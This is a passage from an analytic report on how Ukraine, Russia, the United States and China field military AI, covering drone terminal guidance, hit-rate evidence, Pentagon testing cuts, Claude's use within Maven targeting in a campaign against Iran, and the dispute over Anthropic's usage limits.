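Russia has fired Kinzhal missiles, which it describes as hypersonic, at targets in Ukraine, and Ukraine says its American-made Patriot batteries have shot some of them down. Because the Kinzhal is a ballistic missile launched from an aircraft, its record is weak evidence about the Avangard, which glides for much longer and has a different mission.

Interceptions of this kind are consistent with what analysts expected. Sayler quotes the physicist James Acton, who argued that defences covering a small area could plausibly adapt to hypersonic missiles, but that defending the whole United States this way would take an unaffordable number of batteries. Protecting a likely target with a nearby Patriot battery is much easier than protecting a continent.

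An interception also does not show that the missile was unreliable, because a good defence can shoot down a Kinzhal that is working exactly as its designers intended. A missile that breaks up on its own, however, has malfunctioned. To judge whether Russia fielded the Kinzhal too early, analysts would need to know how many missiles it launched, how many malfunctioned and how close the rest came to their targets, none of which is included in counts of interceptions.

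Each attack also gives Ukraine's defenders radar tracks and sometimes wreckage to study, a disadvantage that Russia avoids with a weapon it keeps in reserve.

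## Autonomous drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine

Russia put the Uran-9, an armed ground robot about the size of a small tank, into service nine months after one of its own defence researchers reported that it had failed in Syria. Soldiers steer the robot by radio from a command post. The researcher, Andrei Anisimov of a Defence Ministry research institute, described its combat trials at a conference in St Petersburg in April 2018. According to Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia's unmanned mini-tank*, operators in built-up areas could control it from only 300 to 500 metres away, although it was designed for a range of several kilometres. They lost control 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. Overt Defense's *Russia's Killer UGV "Not Able to Perform the Assigned Tasks"* (2019) adds that the sensors and weapons were useless on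 the move because nothing stabilised them. It quotes an unnamed analyst who thought ground robots would need another 10 to 15 years before they could handle such work.

The encyclopedia article *Uran 9* reports that the Russian army nevertheless took the robot into service in January 2019. It also cites an industry source who claimed that the vehicle had performed well in Syria and that engineers were improving its range, response time and data link. They may have fixed some faults by January, but nine months is a short time for a redesign. The article dates the robot's first use in a defence exercise to August 2021, although it also lists the Uran-9 in the Vostok drills of 2018. The official date of entry into service is therefore weak evidence that regular troops could use the robot by then.

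The Uran-9 failed largely because it depended on a human operator connected by radio. Code and Dagger's *Tested in Syria, Russia's Ground Killbots Aren't Up to Snuff, Yet* cites the analyst Samuel Bendett, who listed the Uran-9's low autonomy and short communications range among the wider problems of Russian ground robots. In the present war, both armies use AI mainly to keep drones working when the radio link fails.

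### The last few hundred metres

Most attack drones at the front are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters that a pilot steers through video goggles. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that block radio signals within about 200 to 300 metres, so a pilot often loses the drone just before it arrives. Hills and buildings can also cut the signal, and a delay of two or three seconds makes a moving vehicle very hard to hit.

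Kateryna Bondar's March 2025 study for the Washington think tank CSIS, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, describes the remedy, known as terminal or last-mile guidance. The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target on the video and flips a switch to lock on to it. One program on a small onboard computer then follows the target from image to image while another steers, so the drone carries on if jamming cuts the link. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a module with a camera and computer for $50 to $100 that fits common FPV drones. Another system, VGI-9, can also hold a drone's height, speed and direction through a jammed area so the pilot can take over again on the far side.

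An article reposted as *Ukranian Drones* describes one such attack in 2025. A pilot pointed a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture backed by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, at a building used by Russian soldiers. He handed control to the drone and then lost the signal. The drone hit an outside wall. Earlier drones under human control had missed. Nobody knew whether the explosion had hurt any soldiers.

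Ukrainian interceptor drones work the same way. The operator locks on to a Russian Shahed attack drone, and the interceptor flies to it by itself, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель*.

### Navigation and target search

Long-range drones must navigate without satellite signals because Russia jams a strip about 60 kilometres wide along the border. An onboard computer can locate the drone by comparing what its sensors detect with stored satellite images and terrain data. Ukraine's Lyutyi, which reportedly carried out up to 80 per cent of the successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, can fly parts of its route on its own. Planners often give such drones routes with more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid air defences. But Bondar found that a person mainly flew the Lyutyi's final approach by hand, even to a target 1,250 kilometres away.

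Drones that search for targets without an operator are newer, and their use is harder to confirm. In early 2025 Bondar found that systems in this war typically did not find, select and attack targets independently. By May 2026 Ukraine was using Hornet drones that look for targets after launch, according to *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026). An expert at the defence publisher Janes said that Ukraine could launch hundreds of them towards a rough area more than 100 miles away, then use AI to direct them at whatever Russian equipment they found.

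If the Hornet works as he described, it may be a fully autonomous weapon. Yet the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, from September 2026, states that a human still makes the decision to strike. Operators may confirm each target, or the ministry may count the launch as the decision, which would give humans much less control.

Russia's best-known example is the Lancet, an attack drone that people originally piloted for the whole flight. It has since gained autonomous targeting features, according to *Mutually automated destruction*, an April 2026 New York Times report carried by The Indian Express. American officials told the Times that Russia was building Lancets that could circle and pick their own targets. Russia's defence ministry did not answer the Times' questions, so the claim depends on those officials.

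| System | Side | What the software does | What people do | Date of report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGI-9 and The Fourth Law's module | Ukraine | Fly the last stretch after lock-on | Find the target and lock on | March 2025 |
| Bumblebee | Ukraine | Flies the last stretch after lock-on | Find the target and hand over control | 2025 |
| Lyutyi | Ukraine | Navigates parts of the route | Plan the route and mostly fly the final approach | March 2025 |
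| Hornet | Ukraine | Finds and tracks targets in an area | Choose the area and launch; may also confirm targets | May 2026 |
| Lancet | Russia | Some targeting; a version that picks its own targets is in development | Piloted the original version | April 2026 |

### What the hit rates show

Bondar reports that guidance raises the share of attacks that hit from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. These figures come from interviews with several Ukrainian military organisations and companies, which agreed on them, and not from a count of flights. Some of the companies sell the guidance modules. Nover's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* mentions that Bondar once advised the Ukrainian government.

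Even if the figures are right, they may overstate the benefit of guidance. Highly skilled pilots reported hitting 30 to 50 per cent of the time without it, so for them the gain may be closer to a doubling. A "hit" also means only that the drone landed within a reasonable distance of its target, so it will probably strike a tank, but not necessarily where the armour is thin. Finally, only about 10,000 of the nearly two million drones Ukraine bought in 2024 were guided. If commanders gave these to their best units or saved them for easy targets, some of the difference in hit rates would not be due to the software.

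Ukraine ran its first large single-scenario trial of terminal guidance in September 2026. Seven manufacturers each had up to three attempts. On each attempt, the drone had to fly two kilometres, detect and lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Two hits were enough to pass. Six of the seven manufacturers passed and received a recommendation for procurement.

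If a system's true hit rate is p, its chance of passing this test is

3p² − 2p³

A system that hits 75 per cent of the time would have an 84 per cent chance of passing, so about six of seven such systems would pass, which matches the trial result. A system that hits 15 per cent of the time would have only a 6 per cent chance. The trial fits the interview figures well and makes it very unlikely that most of these systems are as poor as an ordinary unguided drone. But it cannot measure their hit rates precisely, since a system that hits only half the time has an even chance of passing.

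The ministry didn't mention jamming, decoys or bad weather in its description of the trial. Bondar found that target recognition works well in controlled conditions but worse in combat, where both armies use inflatable tanks and camouflage, and fog or dense buildings interfere with the sensors. Hit rates are probably lower at the front than on the test range.

The trial is still better evidence than the makers' own claims. In early 2025, VGI-9's makers and a rival company, ZIR, claimed that their systems could hit vehicles moving at 80 and 64 kilometres an hour, but Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* said that Ukraine's AI drones could not yet hit moving trucks. The 2026 result suggests that several products can now perform at least a simple version of this task.

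The ministry also says that successful strikes with AI guidance rose tenfold between January and September 2026. The increase could come entirely from using more guided drones, and the ministry gives no starting number. Bondar had estimated that the army wanted guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, according to Breaking Defense (2025). In September 2026 the ministry still said guidance "needs to be scaled up", so the army may have missed that target.

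### When a drone that often fails is worth using

If a drone costs c and hits with probability p, each hit costs c/p on average. Suppose an ordinary FPV drone costs $500 and hits 15 per cent of the time. Each hit then costs about $3,300. A $100 guidance module that raised the hit rate to 75 per cent would cut this to $800. The module would pay for itself even if it raised the hit rate to only 18 per cent, so an army that cares about wasting money could sensibly buy a guided drone that fails 82 per cent of the time.

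Guidance has an even greater advantage in heavily jammed areas, where an unguided drone may have almost no chance of success. However, Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army Research Centre, explains that some FPV drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the signal and makes jamming useless. The pilot keeps control until impact. Jamming gave both armies a reason to try AI, but AI wasn't their only way to deal with it.

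Long-range attacks succeed less often. Only about 10 per cent of Ukrainian drones reach well-defended Russian targets, according to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*, which reports research by RUSI, a British defence institute. Euromaidan Press' *Only 10% of Ukraine's deep strikes hit their targets* (2025) reports that Ukraine must launch 100 to 150 drones, costing up to $80,000 each, for ten to get through. Each drone that arrives therefore costs up to $0.8 million to $1.2 million. That may be good value if it sets fire to a refinery, but not if it only slightly damages a hardened factory. As with the Kinzhal, losses to air defences are weak evidence of how reliable the drones are.

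All these calculations assume that a drone that fails misses its target, which wastes little more than the drone. Hitting the wrong people is much worse, and none of the hit rates above measure how often it happens. An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that a drone flying 200 kilometres on its own could develop an error and threaten friendly forces or civilians. He thought operators would remain necessary for at least the medium term.

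Small error rates matter when so many drones are in use. Ukraine used more than 200,000 a month on average in 2025, according to Molloy. If all of them chose their own targets and one in 1,000 attacked the wrong people, there would be about 200 such attacks a month. By the rule given earlier, it would take about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that the error rate was below one in 1,000. The September trial had at most 21 attempts, and a system could pass with one miss in three.

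Terminal guidance is much easier to justify than target search. The drone may miss in both cases, but with terminal guidance a person has at least looked at the target first.

### Urgency or indifference

Neither Russia nor Ukraine has an AI industry to match those of the United States and China, yet both fielded AI-guided drones early. Terminal guidance doesn't need the most advanced AI, so this is weak evidence that slower developers can overtake faster ones by accepting more failure. Ukrainian companies start from free, open-source image-recognition software, train small models on small sets of pictures and run them on cheap chips. The American company Skydio was using software to track objects from consumer drones in 2014, so the basic technique was at least ten years old when Ukraine ordered its first 10,000 guided drones. A lead in large language models would have helped little with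 it.

Urgency or indifference could explain the rest, and Ukraine's case helps to distinguish them. Ukraine is a democracy fighting mostly on its own land, where a stray drone may kill its own soldiers or citizens, so its government has strong reasons to care about failure. It still fielded AI weapons early, so indifference cannot explain every early deployment. It did so because it has far fewer soldiers than Russia and wants machines to take its soldiers' place in combat, an aim Bondar calls "an existential necessity". Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, similarly argues that a threat to a country's existence can speed up adoption, while peacetime habits and procedures hold American forces back.

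Ukraine also behaves roughly as a government in urgent need should. It tests products before recommending them, lets units decide when to use autonomous guidance and says that people must approve strikes. But some of this restraint may come from necessity. Bondar attributes the absence of full autonomy mainly to immature technology, and the army's long-term aim is to automate as much as it usefully can. Ukraine has no legal definition of an autonomous weapon. In *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, the state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media asks whether ethics is a luxury for a country at war. Ukraine may loosen its limits if the technology improves and the war continues.

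Ukraine's example shows that early use can be explained without indifference, though Russia may still be indifferent. Russia is not fighting for its survival, but its soldiers face the same jamming and lose the same kind of cheap drone, so they too would benefit from guidance even if it often failed.

The Uran-9 is better evidence of a looser Russian standard, since Russia accepted it in peacetime at home and had no obvious emergency that a remote-controlled tank could solve. But pressure to meet a target could also explain the decision. According to the New York Times report, Russian planners had set a goal in 2014 of making 30 per cent of the country's combat power autonomous by 2025, which would give officials a reason to declare robots ready. To compare the two armies properly, an outsider would need to know how often each one's drones attack the wrong people and what its commanders change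 afterwards.

### From battlefield report to software update

The war forces both sides to change their drones constantly. Molloy interviewed 38 people, including Ukrainian soldiers and engineers and Australian officials, and describes cycles of innovation "measured in weeks rather than months or years". This timescale is for drones and countermeasures in general, not for individual software updates.

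Bondar's study shows how an update can happen so fast:

1. Soldiers report a failure, such as a new kind of decoy that fools the software, or send back footage of it.
2. The company adds these images to its training data. The Ministry of Defence can also select relevant material from its own larger collection and let companies train on it in a protected setting.
3. Engineers retrain the model, which takes little time because it is small.
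4. They load the new version on to the same guidance modules, without redesigning the drone.

Fitting a module to a new type of drone takes longer, from several weeks to a month in ZIR's case. Buying is also becoming quicker. The defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in 2026 that Ukraine had simplified approval and would put 80 per cent of resources into products that battlefield data showed to be effective and 20 per cent into new technology (*A new type of FPV drone has been tested in Ukraine*, The Odessa Journal). A manufacturer whose drones fail at the front should therefore lose orders fairly soon.

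Failure rates may not fall even when one side learns faster, because the enemy learns too. In 2023 Ukrainian FPV drones mostly used two radio frequencies, 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 they used a range from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and Russia needed many more jammers to cover it. Russia's Rubicon Centre, a specialised unit, also hunts Ukrainian drone operators, according to RUSI research reported in Forces News. In terms of the earlier model, combat raises both the rate at which engineers improve a weapon and the rate at which its performance decays. Bondar adds that either side can copy the other's hardware within weeks. Encrypted software takes longer to copy, so an early lead in guidance may last longer than one in airframes.

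Skydio's experience shows how much an advanced developer can miss by staying away from the fighting. Its X2 drone followed American military requirements from the early 2010s, which assumed little jamming. The drone used fixed frequencies, and in Ukraine it lost contact with its operators, which damaged the company's reputation. Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 and used what they learned in a new model, the X10D, which can resist jamming and navigate without satellites. The company has since sent about 1,000 drones to Ukraine.

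### Whether early use has narrowed the gap

Ukraine has probably caught up with or passed richer countries in some parts of drone warfare, such as guidance under jamming. It also has data they lack. The Hornet's software was trained on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment in this war, which no test range can easily supply. Russia has gained as well, and American officials thought it was ahead of the United States in building factories for advanced drones, according to the New York Times report.

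But this knowledge is narrow. A model that recognises Russian trucks on Ukrainian roads may do badly against other vehicles in another climate, and it does not help a country build more capable general AI. Ground robots have gained less. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground vehicles and FPV drones and no infantry, but people still steered every machine by remote control, as with the Uran-9.

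American companies also learn from the war in Ukraine. Skydio took lessons home, and Shield AI tested its V-BAT reconnaissance drone there against seven powerful jammers at once. When a leading country's developers can learn from another country's war, early use by a slower state also helps the leader.

Ukraine's skill with drones has not won it the war. RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with 'Drones'* argued in 2025 that Ukraine was still taking heavy casualties and slowly losing ground, although it led the world in developing and using drones. Ukraine might have lost much more ground without them, since Molloy attributes about 80 per cent of battlefield casualties and 60 to 70 per cent of Russia's damaged and destroyed equipment to drones. Humans piloted most of those drones until the end of the flight, so the figures are little help in judging what AI guidance has added.

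## Artificial intelligence in the American armed forces

In the earlier model, State A develops weapons faster than State B but demands more reliability. In military AI, the United States looks like State A. Its companies build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, known as frontier models, and the Pentagon has had ethical principles for AI since 2020. Since 2025, however, the Pentagon's leaders have treated delay as the greater danger. If State A accepted a 10 per cent failure rate, as State B does, it would field its weapon after 3.2 years instead of 7.8, more than two years before State B. State B could then no longer deploy first by accepting that failure rate.

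### The rules on autonomous weapons

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is the main American policy on autonomous weapons. According to Steckler, it requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it is deliberately vague about what "appropriate" means. An officer who approves each target could claim to comply, and perhaps so could one who chooses only the area and time of an attack.

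The directive is one of the few Biden-era AI policies that President Donald Trump's administration has not rescinded, though it required an update by September 2026. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) notes that the push for AI weapons has exposed a lack of agreement on what an "autonomous weapon" is. Rules that depend on the definition do not cover weapons that fall outside it.

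Federal law separately requires operational testing of weapons. In 2021 the Pentagon added six "Responsible AI" tenets on matters such as verification and monitoring. These are weaker than rules. Alissa Czyz, who directed a GAO review of the tenets, notes in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that they come from a memo rather than a department instruction.

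None of these policies sets a maximum failure rate. In practice, the reliability the United States demands depends largely on who does the testing and how long they have.

### Cuts to the testing office

In May 2025 Hegseth reorganised DOT&E, the office whose reports supply much of the public evidence on the Predator, the missile interceptors and Dark Eagle. Steckler says the reorganisation cut nearly 74 per cent of the office's staff and 80 per cent of its budget. War on the Rocks, a national-security website, says it cut roughly half the staff and that the office had seven days to carry this out. The two staff figures may differ because one includes contractors. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list.

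The cuts left written requirements as strict as before, but made it less likely that anyone outside a programme would find out whether a weapon met them. Two former heads of testing warned that troops could end up with "shiny new tools that fail when it matters most".

There is also a case against long testing. Steckler cites a RAND estimate that testing takes up 21 per cent of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15 per cent for guided weapons. He also describes the Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter that the Navy ordered in 2012 to meet an urgent need. It first flew a year later, but the Navy spent six years developing and assessing it before clearing it for operations in 2019. Accidents still grounded the fleet in 2020, and in 2024 the Navy decided to give up the aircraft. Supporters of the cuts could say that the long wait did little to improve safety, but the accidents could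 equally mean that the helicopter needed all of that testing.

The Pentagon also has few specialists in AI safety. Its Responsible AI Division had filled only three of ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. War on the Rocks reports that the division began developing clearer testing procedures in the spring, then lost staff to a resignation scheme and an order to return to the office.

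### The January 2026 strategy

The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, made its case for speed in an AI strategy dated 9 January. In it Hegseth writes that "speed wins" and ranks the risks of "imperfect alignment" below those of "not moving fast enough". Alignment means how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend, so he is openly accepting some unpredictable operation as the price of speed. He gave several orders to put this into practice:

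- The department should be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and should make this a primary criterion when it buys them.
- A Barrier Removal Board, meeting monthly, can waive any requirement that is not in statute. Hegseth names testing and certification among the possible "blockers".
- Seven "pace-setting projects" must hold their first demonstrations within six months. One of them is to develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes.
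- Officials will review the funding of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI.

Hegseth also asked for measures of deployment speed, usage and effect on missions, and for benchmarks of whether a model is "objective". He did not ask for a measure of how often models fail. The measure of effect on missions should reflect failures, but only if someone traces them to the software.

The speed at which AI models improve helps justify the 30-day target. Hegseth argues that frontier models are becoming "smarter and more robust every day". Suppose a company releases a new version every three months, and each version makes half as many errors as the last. A force that spent six months testing each version would always be two versions behind, and its model would make four times as many errors as the newest one.

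However, a new version of a model can make fewer errors without being more predictable. Experienced users may know which tasks the old version gets wrong, but not where the new version's rarer errors will occur. An update can also introduce new faults.

Testing does not use up software as it does missiles, so testers can run many trials in a month. At about 100 a day, they could complete the 2,995 failure-free trials needed to show 99.9 per cent reliability. Finding 2,995 realistic cases, and experts to judge the answers, is harder in that time.

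On 5 June, Trump signed a national security memorandum that calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". One of its four pillars is assurance, meaning checks that AI is reliable and controllable. The memorandum orders standard testing methods and a reserve of outside experts, but War on the Rocks objects that it neither makes a particular office responsible for assurance nor provides money for it.

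In September Hegseth issued a memo on weapons that shoot down drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, he told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using such a weapon, and required a signed explanation for every rejected request. He reissued the memo in November as a "corrected copy" (Vincent 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). It is more careful than the January strategy. Officials may grant interim approval only when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, and a delivery counts as a success only if troops can use the weapon lawfully and safely.

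Over the summer, Hegseth also created a single manager for unmanned systems who reports directly to top leadership, as Williams (2026) describes in *Under new management*. On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, the military's twelfth combatant command, according to Peniston (2026) in *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*.

### Claude and Maven in the war with Iran

Seven weeks after the strategy appeared, American forces used Anthropic's frontier model Claude in a large air campaign against Iran. They ran it inside the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software from Project Maven. War on the Rocks reports that Central Command used the combination to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, more than double the pace of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes over 38 days.

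Steckler cites figures from an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial images. According to the official, computer vision, which recognises objects in pictures, raised the number of targets processed in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and adding Claude raised it to 5,000. These figures are not an independent count, but they suggest that finding targets no longer limited the campaign, which averaged about 340 strikes a day.

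Much less is known about errors. In a 2024 Army evaluation, Maven identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. War on the Rocks calls this the most recent public test data and says the Pentagon has no independent way to measure whether the gap has since narrowed. The figures measure object recognition, and an analyst can correct a wrong label before anyone acts on it.

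The same article cites HalluLens, a benchmark on which frontier models invented answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. This is weak evidence about Iran, because answering from supplied intelligence reports is easier than answering from memory.

A human check is useful only if the person has time for it. Intelligence officials have set a goal of 1,000 "high-quality" targeting decisions an hour with Maven. If 20 people shared that work, each would have 72 seconds per decision. People also tend to defer to software whose output seems certain, as the Patriot crews did in 2003, and a language model can present a mistaken target in fluent prose with exact coordinates.

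People misidentify targets without AI too. *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (Sullivan, 2026) cites military researchers who traced about half of the incidents of civilian harm between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification. A fair judgement of Maven would compare its error rate with that of analysts working alone and account for the larger number of targets. If 1 per cent of strikes hit the wrong target, 13,000 strikes would include 130 such errors, even if the software were no less accurate than the people it assisted.

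The worst known case of civilian harm in the campaign was an airstrike on a school in Minab that killed more than 175 children and teachers. The military opened a formal investigation, but the case is unresolved. It is not established that AI played any part in choosing the target. Old intelligence or human misjudgement could also have led to the strike.

### The dispute with Anthropic

In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic insisted on the right to limit the use of Claude for fully autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. The January strategy instead required models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services within 180 days.

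On 27 February the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a national security risk in a dispute over who decides what its model, Claude, is used for. Less than 24 hours later, Sullivan notes, the military was reportedly using Claude to begin its operations in Iran, so commanders do not seem to have doubted that the model worked.

One of Anthropic's two limits, the ban on fully autonomous warfare, works like a reliability requirement set by the supplier, because it keeps the model out of a task in which no person would catch its errors. The limit on domestic surveillance is different, since people could object to surveillance even if the software never made a mistake. The Pentagon demanded that the government, not a company, decide whether Claude was reliable enough for fully autonomous warfare, and it could make that demand without claiming that Claude was.

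War on the Rocks argues that leaving such decisions to private companies is hard to defend, but that the government's claim to be the sole judge is weak when it cannot properly test what it buys. Trump's June memorandum went further and ordered the department to end contracts with companies that limit how it may use their technology. This rewards suppliers for imposing fewer restrictions, whether or not their models are more reliable.

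The dispute also gave testers more to do. On 1 May the Pentagon raised the number of companies allowed to supply frontier models to its most secret networks from one to eight. If each company released a new model every three months, testers would face 32 models a year, with a month to test each. An American appeals court has since upheld the blacklisting of Anthropic, according to a headline in C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

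### Where the time goes

Looser requirements speed up fielding only if the requirements were causing the delay. The Replicator programme suggests that other causes can matter more. In 2023 the Pentagon promised to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Steckler reports that it had delivered only hundreds of drones by August 2025. Most were Switchblades, small flying munitions that cost about $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000.

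Two officials who worked on Replicator blamed bureaucracy for its shortfall in drones. The programme had no budget of its own, so it depended on money from the armed services, which insisted on their usual contracts. A committee of the services chose the aircraft, and separate offices then managed the Switchblade's airframe and its munition. Weak American manufacturing made the shortfall worse. Strict testing did not cause it. Steckler writes that limited early testing had left the Switchblade unprepared for Russian jamming, so the programme also bought a drone with a known weakness.

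Steckler sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups. Using drones as his example, he finds that most have little to do with how many failures the Pentagon will accept.

| Obstacle | Example |
|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-detection models perform about 30 per cent worse on small onboard computers than in the laboratory |
| Culture | The Army kept pairing helicopters with an ageing drone, the Shadow, for a decade |
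| Bureaucracy | Replicator's split responsibilities |
| Politics | Lawmakers repeatedly blocked the retirement of an old surveillance drone |
| Industry | American drone makers struggle to replace cheap Chinese parts |
| Testing | The Fire Scout's six years of development and assessment |
| Integration into units | Ukrainian drone pilots need about three months of training to be minimally effective |
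| Human oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan sometimes waited an hour for permission to fire |

A lower reliability requirement would mainly shorten testing. It could also ease some technical problems and limits on human control, but battery factories would still have to be built and pilots trained.

Software avoids some of these obstacles but faces others. War on the Rocks reports that a single authorisation to run a system on a government network can take 12 to 18 months, so the 30-day target looks hard to meet, although the Barrier Removal Board may be able to waive some of the steps. The Pentagon also missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its pace-setting projects and has made no statement about their status, so it is unclear whether the delay is short or the projects are in serious trouble.

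The United States can sometimes field a drone quickly. SpektreWorks, a firm with perhaps as few as 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025 for an attack drone called LUCAS, and American forces were flying it in combat within a year. The firm had reverse-engineered the Iranian Shahed, so, like the Soviet designers who copied Western equipment, it could start from a weapon that already worked. The quick development of LUCAS is therefore poor evidence that the United States was willing to accept more failures.

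### What the auditors found

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines how the Pentagon carries out its Responsible AI policy. In February the department had 378 recorded uses of AI. The auditors surveyed officials about ten of them, including target recognition and AI agents. A majority had taken at least first steps towards following the policy's six tenets.

Six officials had identified risks in using their system in an operational environment, which is partly reassuring because a team can address a risk it has identified. More worryingly, four officials reported requirements that did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment. Without monitoring, the Pentagon could miss any drift in performance after testing.

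The ten selected projects, some of them at an early stage, are not representative of all 378, but GAO also found gaps at the department level. By April 2026 the department had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for Responsible AI, and the working council meant to settle common problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The council resumed meeting months before the January strategy, so the strategy did not cause all of the neglect.

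### Urgency or a looser standard

Hegseth justifies the changes by describing a race with adversaries, and he asks officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". According to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, adds that the department has historically used too little AI. If both are right, each year of delay does more harm than officials used to assume, and a higher failure rate becomes acceptable.

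However, a government in urgent need should spend more on finding and limiting failures, but the Pentagon cut its testing staff eight months before it announced the race and has left most of its Responsible AI posts empty. Iran also did not threaten the survival of the United States in the way that Russia threatens Ukraine's.

Another possible explanation, besides indifference, is that American leaders sincerely believe testing offices add months of delay and find little. They have also been bolder with software than with weapons. The strategy offers AI models to three million military and civilian staff, but even a strict government might do the same, because a wrong answer in an office does much less harm than a strike on the wrong target.

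The United States therefore seems to have loosened its requirement a good deal for decision-support systems, including some that help choose targets. There is less evidence that it has done so for autonomous weapons. Steckler expects commanders to keep their authority over the use of force in the near term, and immature technology would hold back fully autonomous drones regardless of the rules.

### Whether reliability speeds adoption

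The Pentagon's 2022 plan argued that care and speed did not conflict, because responsible AI would build trust and troops who trusted a system would adopt it sooner. GAO repeats the argument. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that the department accepted both of GAO's recommendations. War on the Rocks warns that operators will bypass a model whose failures nobody has mapped.

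Troops have sometimes chosen not to use a system they doubted, and in those cases the military gained nothing from making it available. In 2024, during fighting with the Houthis in Yemen, the captain of an American warship put off installing an AI software update because he was unsure about using it in combat. Army units began leaving their Shadow drones behind on combat deployments. One company commander said his unit had other reconnaissance systems that were more reliable and more lethal.

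Neither example shows that more testing would have solved the problem. Steckler attributes the captain's decision to a lack of doctrine and training, and the Shadow's limits were already well known. Troops also cannot always avoid a bad weapon. In Vietnam, American marines had to rely on the M-16 rifle even though it often failed.

Troops may also trust a system too much. Commanders relied on Maven in Iran despite its accuracy in 2024. Users quickly notice when a drone crashes or a rifle jams, and they bear the consequences. But a strike on a wrongly identified building may look successful, and the error harms people other than the software's users. Sullivan argues that much of the harm from military AI falls on others in this way, while secrecy hides its mistakes. Distrust is therefore a useful check on visible failures but a weak one on hidden failures.

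Testing can also save time by finding faults before they are expensive to fix. THAAD, an American missile defence system, began tests in 1995 and failed for years. Its manufacturer blamed rushed development and poor quality control, and the first system did not enter service until 2008. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* reports that GAO found the Pentagon could acquire weapons faster if it involved testers earlier, tested in short, repeated rounds and gathered users' views throughout. This finding supports improving tests without necessarily making them longer.

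Ukrainian authorities have cut the time for testing and approval from one or two years to as little as two weeks. Rapid approval works there partly because a bad drone is easy to abandon. A soldier told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it."

Delaying a system to build troops' trust leads to more total use only if the system stays in service long enough. Suppose the Pentagon can field a system now that 30 per cent of units will use, or test it for a year and field a version that 80 per cent will use. After t years, total use is 0.3t for the early version and 0.8(t − 1) for the tested one. The two are equal after 1.6 years, and the tested version is ahead from then on. If a newer model replaces the system before that point, the early version gets more use, though it may also do more harm. The case for waiting is thus stronger for a drone that stays in service for a decade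 than for a language model that its maker replaces every few months, unless the troops' trust carries over from one version to the next.

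## Artificial intelligence in the Chinese armed forces

Public evidence only weakly supports the common premise that China values predictable operation less than the United States does. Horowitz's 2018 scenario, in which the Chinese military relied on battle algorithms more readily than the American military, fits this premise. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), quickly order many kinds of experimental AI. But Chinese military specialists distrust unpredictable systems for much the same reasons as American testers, and there is little sign that the PLA has put its most ambitious systems into ordinary units.

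### The case for a looser standard

Chinese leaders expect a great deal from military AI. In 2017 Xi Jinping told the PLA to speed up "intelligentisation", its term for using AI and other advanced technologies in war. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) quotes a Chinese general who called it a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors. A force that thinks it is behind and sees a chance to catch up may accept more failures out of urgency rather than indifference to them.

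Failures may also harm Chinese leaders less. American auditors and testers publish their complaints, while Chinese specialists who openly criticise the PLA may damage their careers, as Bresnick notes. In the earlier model, a government that can conceal accidents is less likely to lose a programme because of one.

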